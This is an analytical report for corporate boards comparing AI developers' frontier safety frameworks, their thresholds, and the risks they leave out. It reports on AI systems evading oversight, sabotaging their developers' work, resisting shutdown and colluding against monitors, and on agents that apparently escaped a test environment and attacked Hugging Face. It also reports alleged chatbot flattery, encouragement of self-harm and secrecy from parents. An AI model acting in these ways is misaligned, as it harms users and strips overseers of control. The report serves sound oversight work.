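Even for biological weapons, which all three companies treat as a leading danger, the thresholds measure different things. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and another for helping a well-funded team develop new ones. A model crosses the second threshold if it can replace the rare specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic suggests that there may be only hundreds of such specialists,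 and that the baseline might be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a good chatbot could already give in 2023 would count toward the threshold under OpenAI's baseline, but not under a 2023 baseline.

### What happens at a threshold

The developers also make different promises about what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. It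 therefore treats the industry-wide standards as recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development under some conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay developing one until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Neither condition applies in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards. Anthropic says it might pause anyway, but it has not promised to.

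OpenAI's written rule is stricter than Google DeepMind's. At its "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind will not release a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, but it does not require deployment safeguards before continuing development. When judging the risk of misuse, it may also consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker protection.

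A board that copies a competitor's category without reading what follows from it may therefore adopt a much weaker commitment than it intended.

### Two meanings of "cyber"

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for hacking, but a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing the other's.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it removes a bottleneck that stops attackers from operating at scale, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

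Google DeepMind has a single threshold, which a model crosses if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Whether a model crosses it depends on the attackers and their targets as well as on the model.

A model that can find vulnerabilities automatically reaches OpenAI's High level, but it may still be below Google's threshold if software companies use it to fix their products before criminals can attack them. Another model might automate very little but make thousands of mediocre criminals much better at attacking hospitals. The expected harm could be severe enough to meet Google's threshold, while OpenAI would have to decide whether the criminals' lack of skill was a "bottleneck" that the model had removed.

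OpenAI's version is easier to turn into a test than Google's, which is closer to what directors want to know. Both still require judgment. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares developers' thresholds, found that OpenAI's were mostly qualitative and not clearly linked to particular tests.

The two companies also differ on internal use. Google classes hacking as misuse, meaning harm by a "threat actor" who uses or steals a model. It requires its deployment safeguards for hacking only when it releases a model to outsiders, and it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough for misuse by employees. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it widely uses a model that is highly capable at hacking inside the company. Hacking is the only category that triggers such safeguards, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote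 its Preparedness Framework*.

The wording of that requirement helps explain the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's list of required safeguards applies to any model at the High level for hacking, but the accompanying explanation concerns models that can hack and also act alone for long periods. The Midas Project relied on the list, and OpenAI on the explanation.

Google would classify an event like the Hugging Face attack, which involved no malicious user, as misalignment instead of hacking. Directors who asked Google's staff only for a report on cyber risk might never hear about it, although directors who made the same request at OpenAI probably would.

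### How fast is too fast?

The thresholds for automated AI research use more numbers than the others but are still hard to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if the company makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

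Anthropic uses a lower figure than OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Its threshold applies if progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, or if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Doubling means two years of progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes each unit of it three times as effective, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9, so Anthropic would look for an 81-fold gain in a single year.

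In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for a doubling in the rate of progress is not met if other factors cancel out the speedup from AI. For example, if AI tools tripled the pace of research but shortages of chips and good ideas cut it to a third, progress would continue at its old rate. Anthropic reasons that in this situation the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. It also acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

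That reasoning makes sense if the danger is runaway progress, but overall speed matters much less if the danger is that people no longer understand or control how the company builds its models. In the example, AI would be responsible for most of the pace of research, even though the company was moving no faster than before. A board should therefore ask for figures on both the speed of progress and the share of the work AI is doing.

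Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and a higher one for AI that can fully automate, at roughly the same cost, the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

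### How loss of control entered the frameworks

Early frameworks mostly addressed loss of control by focusing on whether a model could sustain itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. OpenAI tracked a broad category called "model autonomy". Google's first framework, from May 2024, also included autonomy as one of its four areas, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

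The focus then moved to AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. It had chosen the original replication threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now thought that the abilities described in that threshold did not justify the next level of protection.

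OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split model autonomy into three categories. It kept tracking self-improvement but made long-range autonomy and self-replication research categories, because it thought its account of how they could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. The tracked list still covers some loss of control, since OpenAI warns that people might fail to keep control of an AI system that improves itself very fast. But a model that resisted shutdown without speeding up AI research would fall mainly under the research categories, which have no thresholds.

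Developers also began to worry about what a model might do inside the company that built it. Google's February 2025 framework covered deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. That September, Google extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) said that Google would probably use models capable of advanced AI research to build other models, so large internal deployments could be dangerous too. Google therefore began to require safety cases for those deployments as well as for releases.

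The difficulty of testing hastened the change at Anthropic. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company liked. Because it did not want to rely on that judgment alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, the company's rewritten policy set a separate threshold for misaligned AI.

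The threshold for sabotage risk depends partly on how people use the model. It applies when an organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide their actions. The systems must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, the threshold applies mainly to models used inside large AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

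Because the definition includes access, a company can approach this threshold without training a new model. It could do so by letting an existing model approve changes to the training software. Directors who hear about risk only when a new model is ready for release would miss that decision.

Since April 2026, Google's version has put the burden of proof on the company. A model reaches the new warning level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses, and may have to monitor the model's written reasoning. The framework puts this risk and AI research in a single category, which the October report on Gemini 4 Argon labels "Loss of Control".

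OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* made loss of control a separate category in May 2026. In the second of its three tiers, a model does sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Its voluntary framework still divides loss of control among self-improvement, hacking and the research categories.

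This division affects which systems a developer examines. A developer that treats loss of control as a side effect of automated research will look for it in the tools its own researchers use. But if a customer gives a coding agent administrator access to a bank's servers, the agent may be very hard to stop even if it contributes nothing to AI research. The developer would need another reason to examine that agent, such as its ability to hack. Anthropic's definition could eventually cover the agent, because the company expects the threshold to extend to governments and other high-stakes settings.

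### Manipulation

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Apart from severity, OpenAI's main argument was that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It mentioned its work with C2PA, a group that develops ways to show where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. It also prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and has staff who investigate influence operations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirmed that the company would handle persuasion through such measures instead.

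Having other rules against a risk is a weak reason to stop tracking it, since OpenAI also has rules against helping people build biological weapons and still tracks that risk. The argument that a developer cannot protect an election by itself is better, but a developer cannot protect a country from an epidemic by itself either, and OpenAI's plan for the most dangerous biological models includes contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness. The case for removal therefore rests mainly on severity.

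Flynn and colleagues said Google's new threshold puts into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes situations, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. They did not argue that manipulation had recently become more dangerous. The EU's code, which obliges Google to assess manipulation, had appeared two months earlier and may have influenced the decision, though they did not give it as a reason.

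OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree on more of the facts than their decisions suggest. Both regard the science as immature. Google DeepMind also accepts that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow harm that people can still correct is a reason not to track a risk. Google DeepMind keeps the risk on its list but uses the same facts to argue against more expensive security for the models concerned.

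Almost any danger can pass or fail a test of severity, depending on how the developer frames the question. If OpenAI asked whether the persuasive models of 2025 could kill thousands of people, it could reasonably answer no. Google instead asks how manipulative a model would have to be before it could cause severe harm. An advertisement that sways a few voters falls far below that level, but a model that could reliably talk military officers into disobeying orders might reach it. OpenAI takes the same approach to self-improvement, setting a Critical threshold for abilities that its models did not yet have.

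The drawback of Google's approach is that a threshold no model will approach for years can make a company look careful while requiring very little of it. Google has at least tested for manipulation. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, the assessment against the manipulation threshold takes up about 11 pages, compared with about five for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for hacking. Length doesn't guarantee quality, but the report makes it hard to argue that a developer cannot test for manipulation at all.

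OpenAI's later position is more persuasive than its original one. When it brought manipulation back in May 2026, OpenAI argued that monitoring after release may control the risk better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for propaganda, because a campaign's success depends on fake accounts, timing and an audience, which do not appear in a test of the model. But how best to control a risk has little bearing on whether it is serious enough to list. A board could accept OpenAI's argument and still name manipulation as a mission-critical risk, asking for reports on what the monitors found instead of test results.

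The two companies may mean different things by manipulation. OpenAI's examples are election interference and coordinated campaigns to influence public opinion, in which most of the people affected may never use the model. Google is concerned with people whose beliefs change as they interact with the model, and it also classes manipulation as misuse. Neither company's definition nor the European code obviously covers a chatbot that encourages self-harm without anyone directing it to.

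### Other developers' lists

METR lists nine other developers with published safety policies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. These four companies' 2025 policies overlapped heavily with the frameworks in the table. Meta's covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's added nuclear and radiological weapons and automated AI research. Microsoft's was similar to Amazon's but treated AI research as part of a broader category, advanced autonomy. xAI divided its framework between malicious use and loss of control, giving loss of control more prominence than the other three did. Meta's version dates from July 14, 2025, and xAI's from August 20, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). A board should check for later versions of all four before assuming that a gap reflects a company's current view.

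Cohere and NVIDIA, which supply AI to businesses, start from the field in which a customer will use a model. This leads them to consider more ordinary failures. Cohere, for example, considers insecure code and unlawful discrimination, which would not meet OpenAI's severity test. The method works best when the developer knows who its customers are and what they are building. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users can't examine each use this way, but it could examine how its largest business customers use its models.

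Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has one of the longest lists of risks, with seven areas including persuasion and collusion between AI systems. Most American developers would treat collusion as part of loss of control, if they considered it. A separate entry makes sense for a company that runs many agents together, because testing agents one at a time cannot show whether they would help each other evade a monitor. OpenAI mentions a model colluding with the AI that oversees it, but only as an example within a research category.

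### Why reputational harm is missing

None of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lists reputational harm as a risk. Anthropic's policy does mention reputation, but as a reason to trust outside reviewers, who should have one to lose if they are not candid.

The developers do not explain the omission, but it follows from the frameworks' focus on severe harm to the public. The thresholds are also based on what a model can do, which does not by itself determine whether customers leave. The same model could do little damage to one company's reputation and ruin another's, depending on what each had promised.

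Developers usually promise to restrict a model, protect it from theft or delay its release when it reaches a threshold. Those steps do nothing about a dishonest statement to customers, and a late release can itself make customers lose trust in the company. A board that considers reputational harm mission-critical will have to look for it in the company's investor disclosures, complaints and contracts, and set its own warning signs.

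## What the lists leave out, and how developers answer

The leading frameworks omit reputational harm and set no thresholds for harm to children, discrimination, seizures of power, job loss or the combined behaviour of many AI agents. Developers usually answer that other policies deal with these risks, and a board needs to know how far it can rely on that answer.

### Twelve frameworks, graded

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has examined these documents more closely than anyone else. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026), graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process.

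Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and up to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something earns a higher score than a statement that it "may". One researcher first scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores look poor partly because the benchmark is a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a developer that adopted the best-scoring provision among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better with provisions that already exist.

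| Developer | Overall | Risk identification | Explains exclusions | Looks for unknown risks | Names risk owners | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 25% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 10% |
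| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 10% | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The score for risk identification combines how well a company's framework covers known risks (40%), whether the company searches for unknown risks (20%), and how carefully it works out the steps that would lead to harm (40%). OpenAI has the highest total, 32%, with 63% for known risks, 0% for unknown risks and 18% for working out the steps. Full marks for unknown risks would have raised its total to 52%.

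Nine of the 12 developers scored zero on looking for unknown risks before release. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new dangers, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of these three commits to a process for finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework committed to one and described its own risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the 2025 version scored zero.

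Meta scores higher on monitoring new risks after release, at 63%. It holds workshops to look for new threats and promises to design tests for any it finds. However, Stelling and colleagues note that this process starts only when a model can carry out a threat from beginning to end, and a partial ability might do damage before then.

Few developers explain why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, G42 and OpenAI scored above 10% for this, and OpenAI lost marks for publishing criteria without showing how each excluded risk failed to meet them. Cohere came last overall, but it does explain why it excludes nuclear weapons and self-replicating models. It considers the research on them too immature, a reason readers can dispute.

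The study measures what companies promise in one document, not what they do. xAI promised to share its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Conversely, Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because its framework did not commit the company to continuing it. The scores also don't measure whether a promise is any good, since a developer can define a threshold clearly and set it far too high. The ranking also depends on what counts as evidence. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers safety research and reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

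Some of the documents are also out of date. The study graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

A larger weakness, for the omissions discussed below, is that the study's checklist refers to broad surveys of AI risk but names only four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. A framework that covered those four, and divided loss of control into its parts, could score well both for coverage and for explaining its exclusions without mentioning children. The study is therefore good evidence that developers do not promise to look for new risks, but it is little help in judging whether they are right to omit the ones critics have already named.

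### Harm to users and children

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. Texas sued later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

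The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when the company had reason to know otherwise. The harms they describe include encouraging or failing to discourage suicide and violence, reinforcing delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. They argue that the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human feeling serve to keep people talking and make them dependent. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they had told it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

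OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take a break (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate this version. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended, and wanted OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until the protections work. Florida's suit cites two shootings. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly urged the alleged gunmen to seek help from real people, and described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool (Sentinel Colorado).

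No court has tested these allegations. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will talk to many people who are already in danger, so a list of tragedies cannot show how many the chatbot caused. To find out, someone would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or compare outcomes before and after an update that made it more agreeable. OpenAI is far better placed to do this than any state.

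Directors can see that the risk is large without settling that question. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media, and Bernard and Hendrix find the new claims against OpenAI very similar. The coalition against OpenAI is so far much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. Still, the settlement suggests that $1 billion may be too low a cost for harmful advice in the earlier invented example, which ranked five risks. If the developer faced even a 5% chance each year of a settlement the size of Meta's, the expected cost would be $0.9 billion a year, more than for any other risk in that example.

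The case for a separate threshold is weaker, because the thresholds in frameworks mostly measure what a model can do, and this harm takes little ability. A developer would do better to base a threshold on the model's behaviour, by measuring how often it responds badly to a user in distress and committing to withdraw an update if that rate reaches a set limit.

The suits also change the directors' legal position. Ten states have alleged in court that ChatGPT harms its users, so OpenAI's directors can hardly say that nobody warned them. They have to find out whether the allegations are true, even if they don't believe them.

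### Discrimination, and other harms made of small cases

Harm can be large in total even if nobody notices it in any single case. Suppose employers use one model to sort 10 million job applications a year, and it wrongly rejects an extra 1% of applicants from a group that makes up a fifth of the total. That adds up to 20,000 extra wrongful rejections a year, but an employer with 500 applicants would see only one of them and have no reason to suspect a problem.

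This gets worse when employers all use the same model, because it may misjudge an applicant in the same way everywhere. When different managers read the applications, someone misjudged by one may do better with the next.

A developer can reply that the employer makes the decision and that employment law already applies to it. Even if the total harm is large, no single event is catastrophic, and the developer can correct the model once somebody finds the fault. These are good reasons not to pause developing a new model over a hiring bias. But they do not show that anybody is looking for the bias, and the developer may be the only party able to see it across thousands of customers. Its staff can test for the bias with little effort by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age. Cohere's framework covers unlawful discrimination, so a developer can include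 such harm in a frontier safety framework, at least if it sells mainly to businesses.

The same reasoning applies to other small, repeated errors, such as the poor tax advice mentioned in the states' suits. A board can judge such harms only if someone adds them up, so it should ask for yearly totals as well as the worst cases.

### Seizing power with AI's help

A person who wants to seize a country by force has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI might do enough of their work that their refusal would no longer prevent the takeover. A small group with control of the most capable models could plan operations, run surveillance and operate weapons with few human accomplices. The group might be a government or the leaders of an AI company, who can use models that nobody outside the company has seen. They might even train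 a model to serve them secretly while it appears to serve everyone.

No one has yet taken over a country this way, so the evidence is reasoning about what models could do. Developers do not dismiss the risk. Anthropic has warned its investors about AI that concentrates power, and the European code suggests that its signatories should consider the same danger.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk would be hard to apply to an AI-assisted coup. They define severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a well-planned coup might involve little of any of these, at least at first. It would meet the criterion of being irremediable if the new rulers could not be removed. But nobody has a good test for whether a model would help with a coup, partly because the tasks involved (drafting orders, sorting intelligence, managing staff) look like ordinary office work.

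Developers can also answer that they already control who uses their models and for what. The best example is Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal had serious consequences, so usage rules can matter in practice. But they constrain customers, and the company's leaders can change them or exempt themselves.

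This is an unusual problem for a board because directors learn about most risks from managers, who in this case may be the risk. Someone in security must therefore be able to report directly to independent directors, and the company must record who changed a model's training or instructions in a log that no single executive can alter. A capability threshold provides neither control. Leaving the risk out of a safety framework is defensible if both controls exist elsewhere.

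### Job loss and slower social change

Job loss differs from the other omissions because it can happen when the model works perfectly and everyone uses it as the developer intended. Critics argue that a framework limited to malfunction and misuse leaves out what may be the technology's largest effect on ordinary people.

Developers have a good answer to the objection that their lists leave out job losses. Pausing one company's model would not save many jobs if its rivals sold similar models, and governments have remedies that companies don't, such as unemployment insurance and taxes. It also doesn't make sense to treat replacing human work as a hazard to contain when that is much of what customers are paying for.

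The answer is less convincing if it means that developers cannot measure the effect. Anthropic already asks whether models could replace its own researchers, and it could ask the same about accountants or translators. Even if the result did not have to trigger a pause, Anthropic could share it with governments and customers early enough for them to prepare. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also use it when they weigh the interests of people the company affects.

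Other changes are slower and harder to trace. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT harms users' critical thinking. Even if they are right, the damage would appear over years and be hard to separate from everything else that affects how people think. It is too early to set a threshold, but the company could reasonably start a long-running study, which would be more useful if it began before most people had become used to the product.

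### Many agents at once

Most safety tests examine one model at a time, while customers and developers increasingly run agents in large numbers. At that scale, even rare actions happen regularly. If an agent attempts something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of including no attempts. A fleet of these agents completing a million tasks a week would make about 100 attempts each week.

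Agents can also affect one another. One may find a password that the others then use, or several may divide a task so that no single agent does anything a monitor would notice. When agents from different companies interact, neither developer sees the whole exchange.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most important evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that it lasted about two and a half days and involved "coordinated actions by hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents". According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. "Coordinated" could mean that engineers had set the agents to work as a team, which is common, or that the agents had organised themselves, which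 would be much more worrying.

Developers can say that this is a form of loss of control, which their frameworks already cover. That is a fair reason not to create another category, but it doesn't answer the objection that their thresholds describe the abilities of a single model. A company could keep the category but test agents together, in the numbers and with the access they will have in use. Of the omissions discussed here, this one is the hardest to defend as deliberate, because the harm can be sudden and severe and can come directly from the models' abilities.

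### The developers' general defence

Developers' general defence is that a frontier safety framework is meant for sudden, severe harms traceable to a model's capabilities. Drastic remedies such as pausing development make sense for an epidemic, which nobody can undo, but would be out of proportion for biased hiring advice, which the company can fix quickly. If the framework covered every harm, staff would spend less time on the ones that could kill thousands. Usage policies and product teams deal with the rest, and people who understand teenagers or employment law are likely to do that better than virologists.

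Most of this is right. It explains why a harm might belong in a different document, but not whether that document deals with the harm adequately. A board can check by asking whether the document sets a threshold, names an owner and requires a report to the board, as the frameworks are supposed to do.

OpenAI's public reply to the states describes safeguards. It does not give a level of harm at which the company would withdraw a model, name anyone who could order the withdrawal, or mention the board. OpenAI may well have internal rules on all three, and one would not expect to find them in a press statement. But the states had been asking for something like this since December 2025, when a coalition of attorneys general wrote to AI companies requesting clear policies on chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, more safety tests, and recall procedures (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys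 general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for its internal policies on its models and for documents on how it keeps users engaged (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*).

Usage policies are the weakest part of the defence. They mostly tell customers what not to do, which helps when the harm comes from a customer's misuse. But a lonely 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot has broken no important rule, and closing the account would hardly solve the problem.

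Product teams can do more, but they have a conflict of interest. Blocking a request for help with a virus loses a company almost no sales, but making a chatbot less flattering may mean that people use it less, so the team that could fix the behaviour may also have targets that reward it. The attorneys general saw this conflict too and asked companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. Whoever is responsible for everyday harm to users therefore needs to be more independent of the business than whoever is responsible for biological risk, but under the general defence, that responsibility tends to stay with the business.

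Most developers' frameworks don't clearly name who is responsible even for catastrophic risks, so directors can't assume that someone is responsible for ordinary harms. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10% or less for naming who is responsible for each risk. Microsoft scored highest because it gives authority to particular senior executives. Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer in 2025, when the company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

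Board reporting is also uneven. OpenAI scored 90% because its board has a safety and security committee that can demand reports and reverse management's decisions. That power could easily cover teenagers' safety. But when a risk has no threshold, no test result requires anyone to bring it to the committee. Someone has to decide that it is worth the directors' time, so an unfavourable finding like Common Sense Media's might reach the board within days or not at all.

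### Too much confidence about the listed dangers

Some critics think developers have named the right dangers but are far too sure they can handle them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that highly capable AI could escape human control. It published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* as Collman, Rogero and Brewer's own view. The paper reviews frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI dated between December 2023 and March 2025.

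They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A careful walker avoids the mines that a detector can find, works on a better detector, and allows for mines that no detector can find yet. They think most frameworks try to avoid the dangers that can already be detected, a few companies do some work on better detection, and little is done to allow for dangers that can't be detected yet.

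Their main complaint is that no framework estimates the total risk the company is creating or the risk that would remain after its safeguards. They want developers to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, of failing to detect it, and of failing to control it. If each chance is only 10%, and the company is safe only if it succeeds at all three, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of dangerous abilities would get through.

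Collman and colleagues also object to treating test results as facts about what a model can do. A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and other people may get more. They illustrate this by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose risks of severe harm", for instance, it should refer to models that it assesses to pose them. The distinction matters because, under a framework built on thresholds, a dangerous model that passes the test may prompt no action.

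The obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, and an invented total would look more reliable than it is. Collman and colleagues reply that developers who carry on are already assuming the risk is acceptable, and that outsiders can at least criticise a number. They cite NASA, which publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. The comparison is imperfect, because NASA can test engines and valves, while much of the uncertainty about AI concerns abilities that no model has yet shown. Giving a range and stating its assumptions would be more honest than giving a single figure, and would still provide much more than the frameworks Collman and colleagues reviewed.

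The three authors believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Directors can reject that and still accept the point about tests. Developers have moved partway towards accepting it. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model when it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability, and Google DeepMind now has a warning level that applies when it cannot rule out a loss of human control. The point about total risk still holds for published commitments. Stelling and colleagues, using different methods and later documents, found no framework that expressed the acceptable level of risk as a probability combined with a severity.

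A company has to address this criticism and the complaint about omissions with the same staff and money, so adding categories leaves less for finding out whether its existing tests work. For biological weapons and loss of control, better tests are probably worth more than new categories. For harm to users, much of the evidence already exists in complaints and conversation records, but someone with authority has to read it.

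### Reasoned exclusions and oversights

Anthropic's 2025 policy left out persuasion because the company believed it was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk of catastrophe from highly persuasive AI was below some stated figure. They did not accept ignorance as a reason, and they were right, because ignorance is a reason to assign someone to study a risk. (OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list in the same year, on different grounds.)

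A board can tell a reasoned exclusion from an oversight by checking the company's record of rejected risks for a written reason, a named owner and a condition for reconsidering. The reason should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. "Other teams handle this" is too vague unless it names the team and what the team does. The owner should be someone with the authority to stop or change a product, whose pay does not depend on that product's growth. The condition should be an event or measurement that somebody other than the owner can check. Stelling and colleagues gave extra credit to frameworks that identify risks the company might monitor later and specify what would have to change before it does.

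For a fictional developer, the entries might look like this. The numbers are invented, and each company would have to set its own.

| Risk left out of the framework | Written reason | Owner | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to distressed users and children | Staff can correct the model quickly, and a separate policy sets limits on its behaviour | Head of user safety, who reports outside the product team | An update raises the rate of harmful replies about suicide by a fifth, or anyone dies after the model encouraged self-harm |
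| Discrimination | The harm depends on how business customers use the model | Chief compliance officer | Paired tests show a gap of more than one percentage point between groups in hiring, lending or housing |
| Seizure of power | Controls on insiders work better than a capability threshold | Head of security, with direct access to independent directors | Anyone changes a model's training or instructions without a second person's approval |
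| Job loss | Pausing one company's model would not prevent it | Chief economist | The company's models can do most of the work of a large occupation at a tenth of the cost |
| Interactions among agents | The company does not run agents in groups | Head of agent engineering | Staff or customers connect more than 20 agents, or agents gain a shared store of passwords |

The last entry could have been reasonable for a small developer in 2024. For any company that now runs hundreds of agents together, the condition has already been met, and a board that had recorded it would know that the exclusion no longer applies. A sentence such as "we do not consider this a priority" includes no condition for ending the exclusion.

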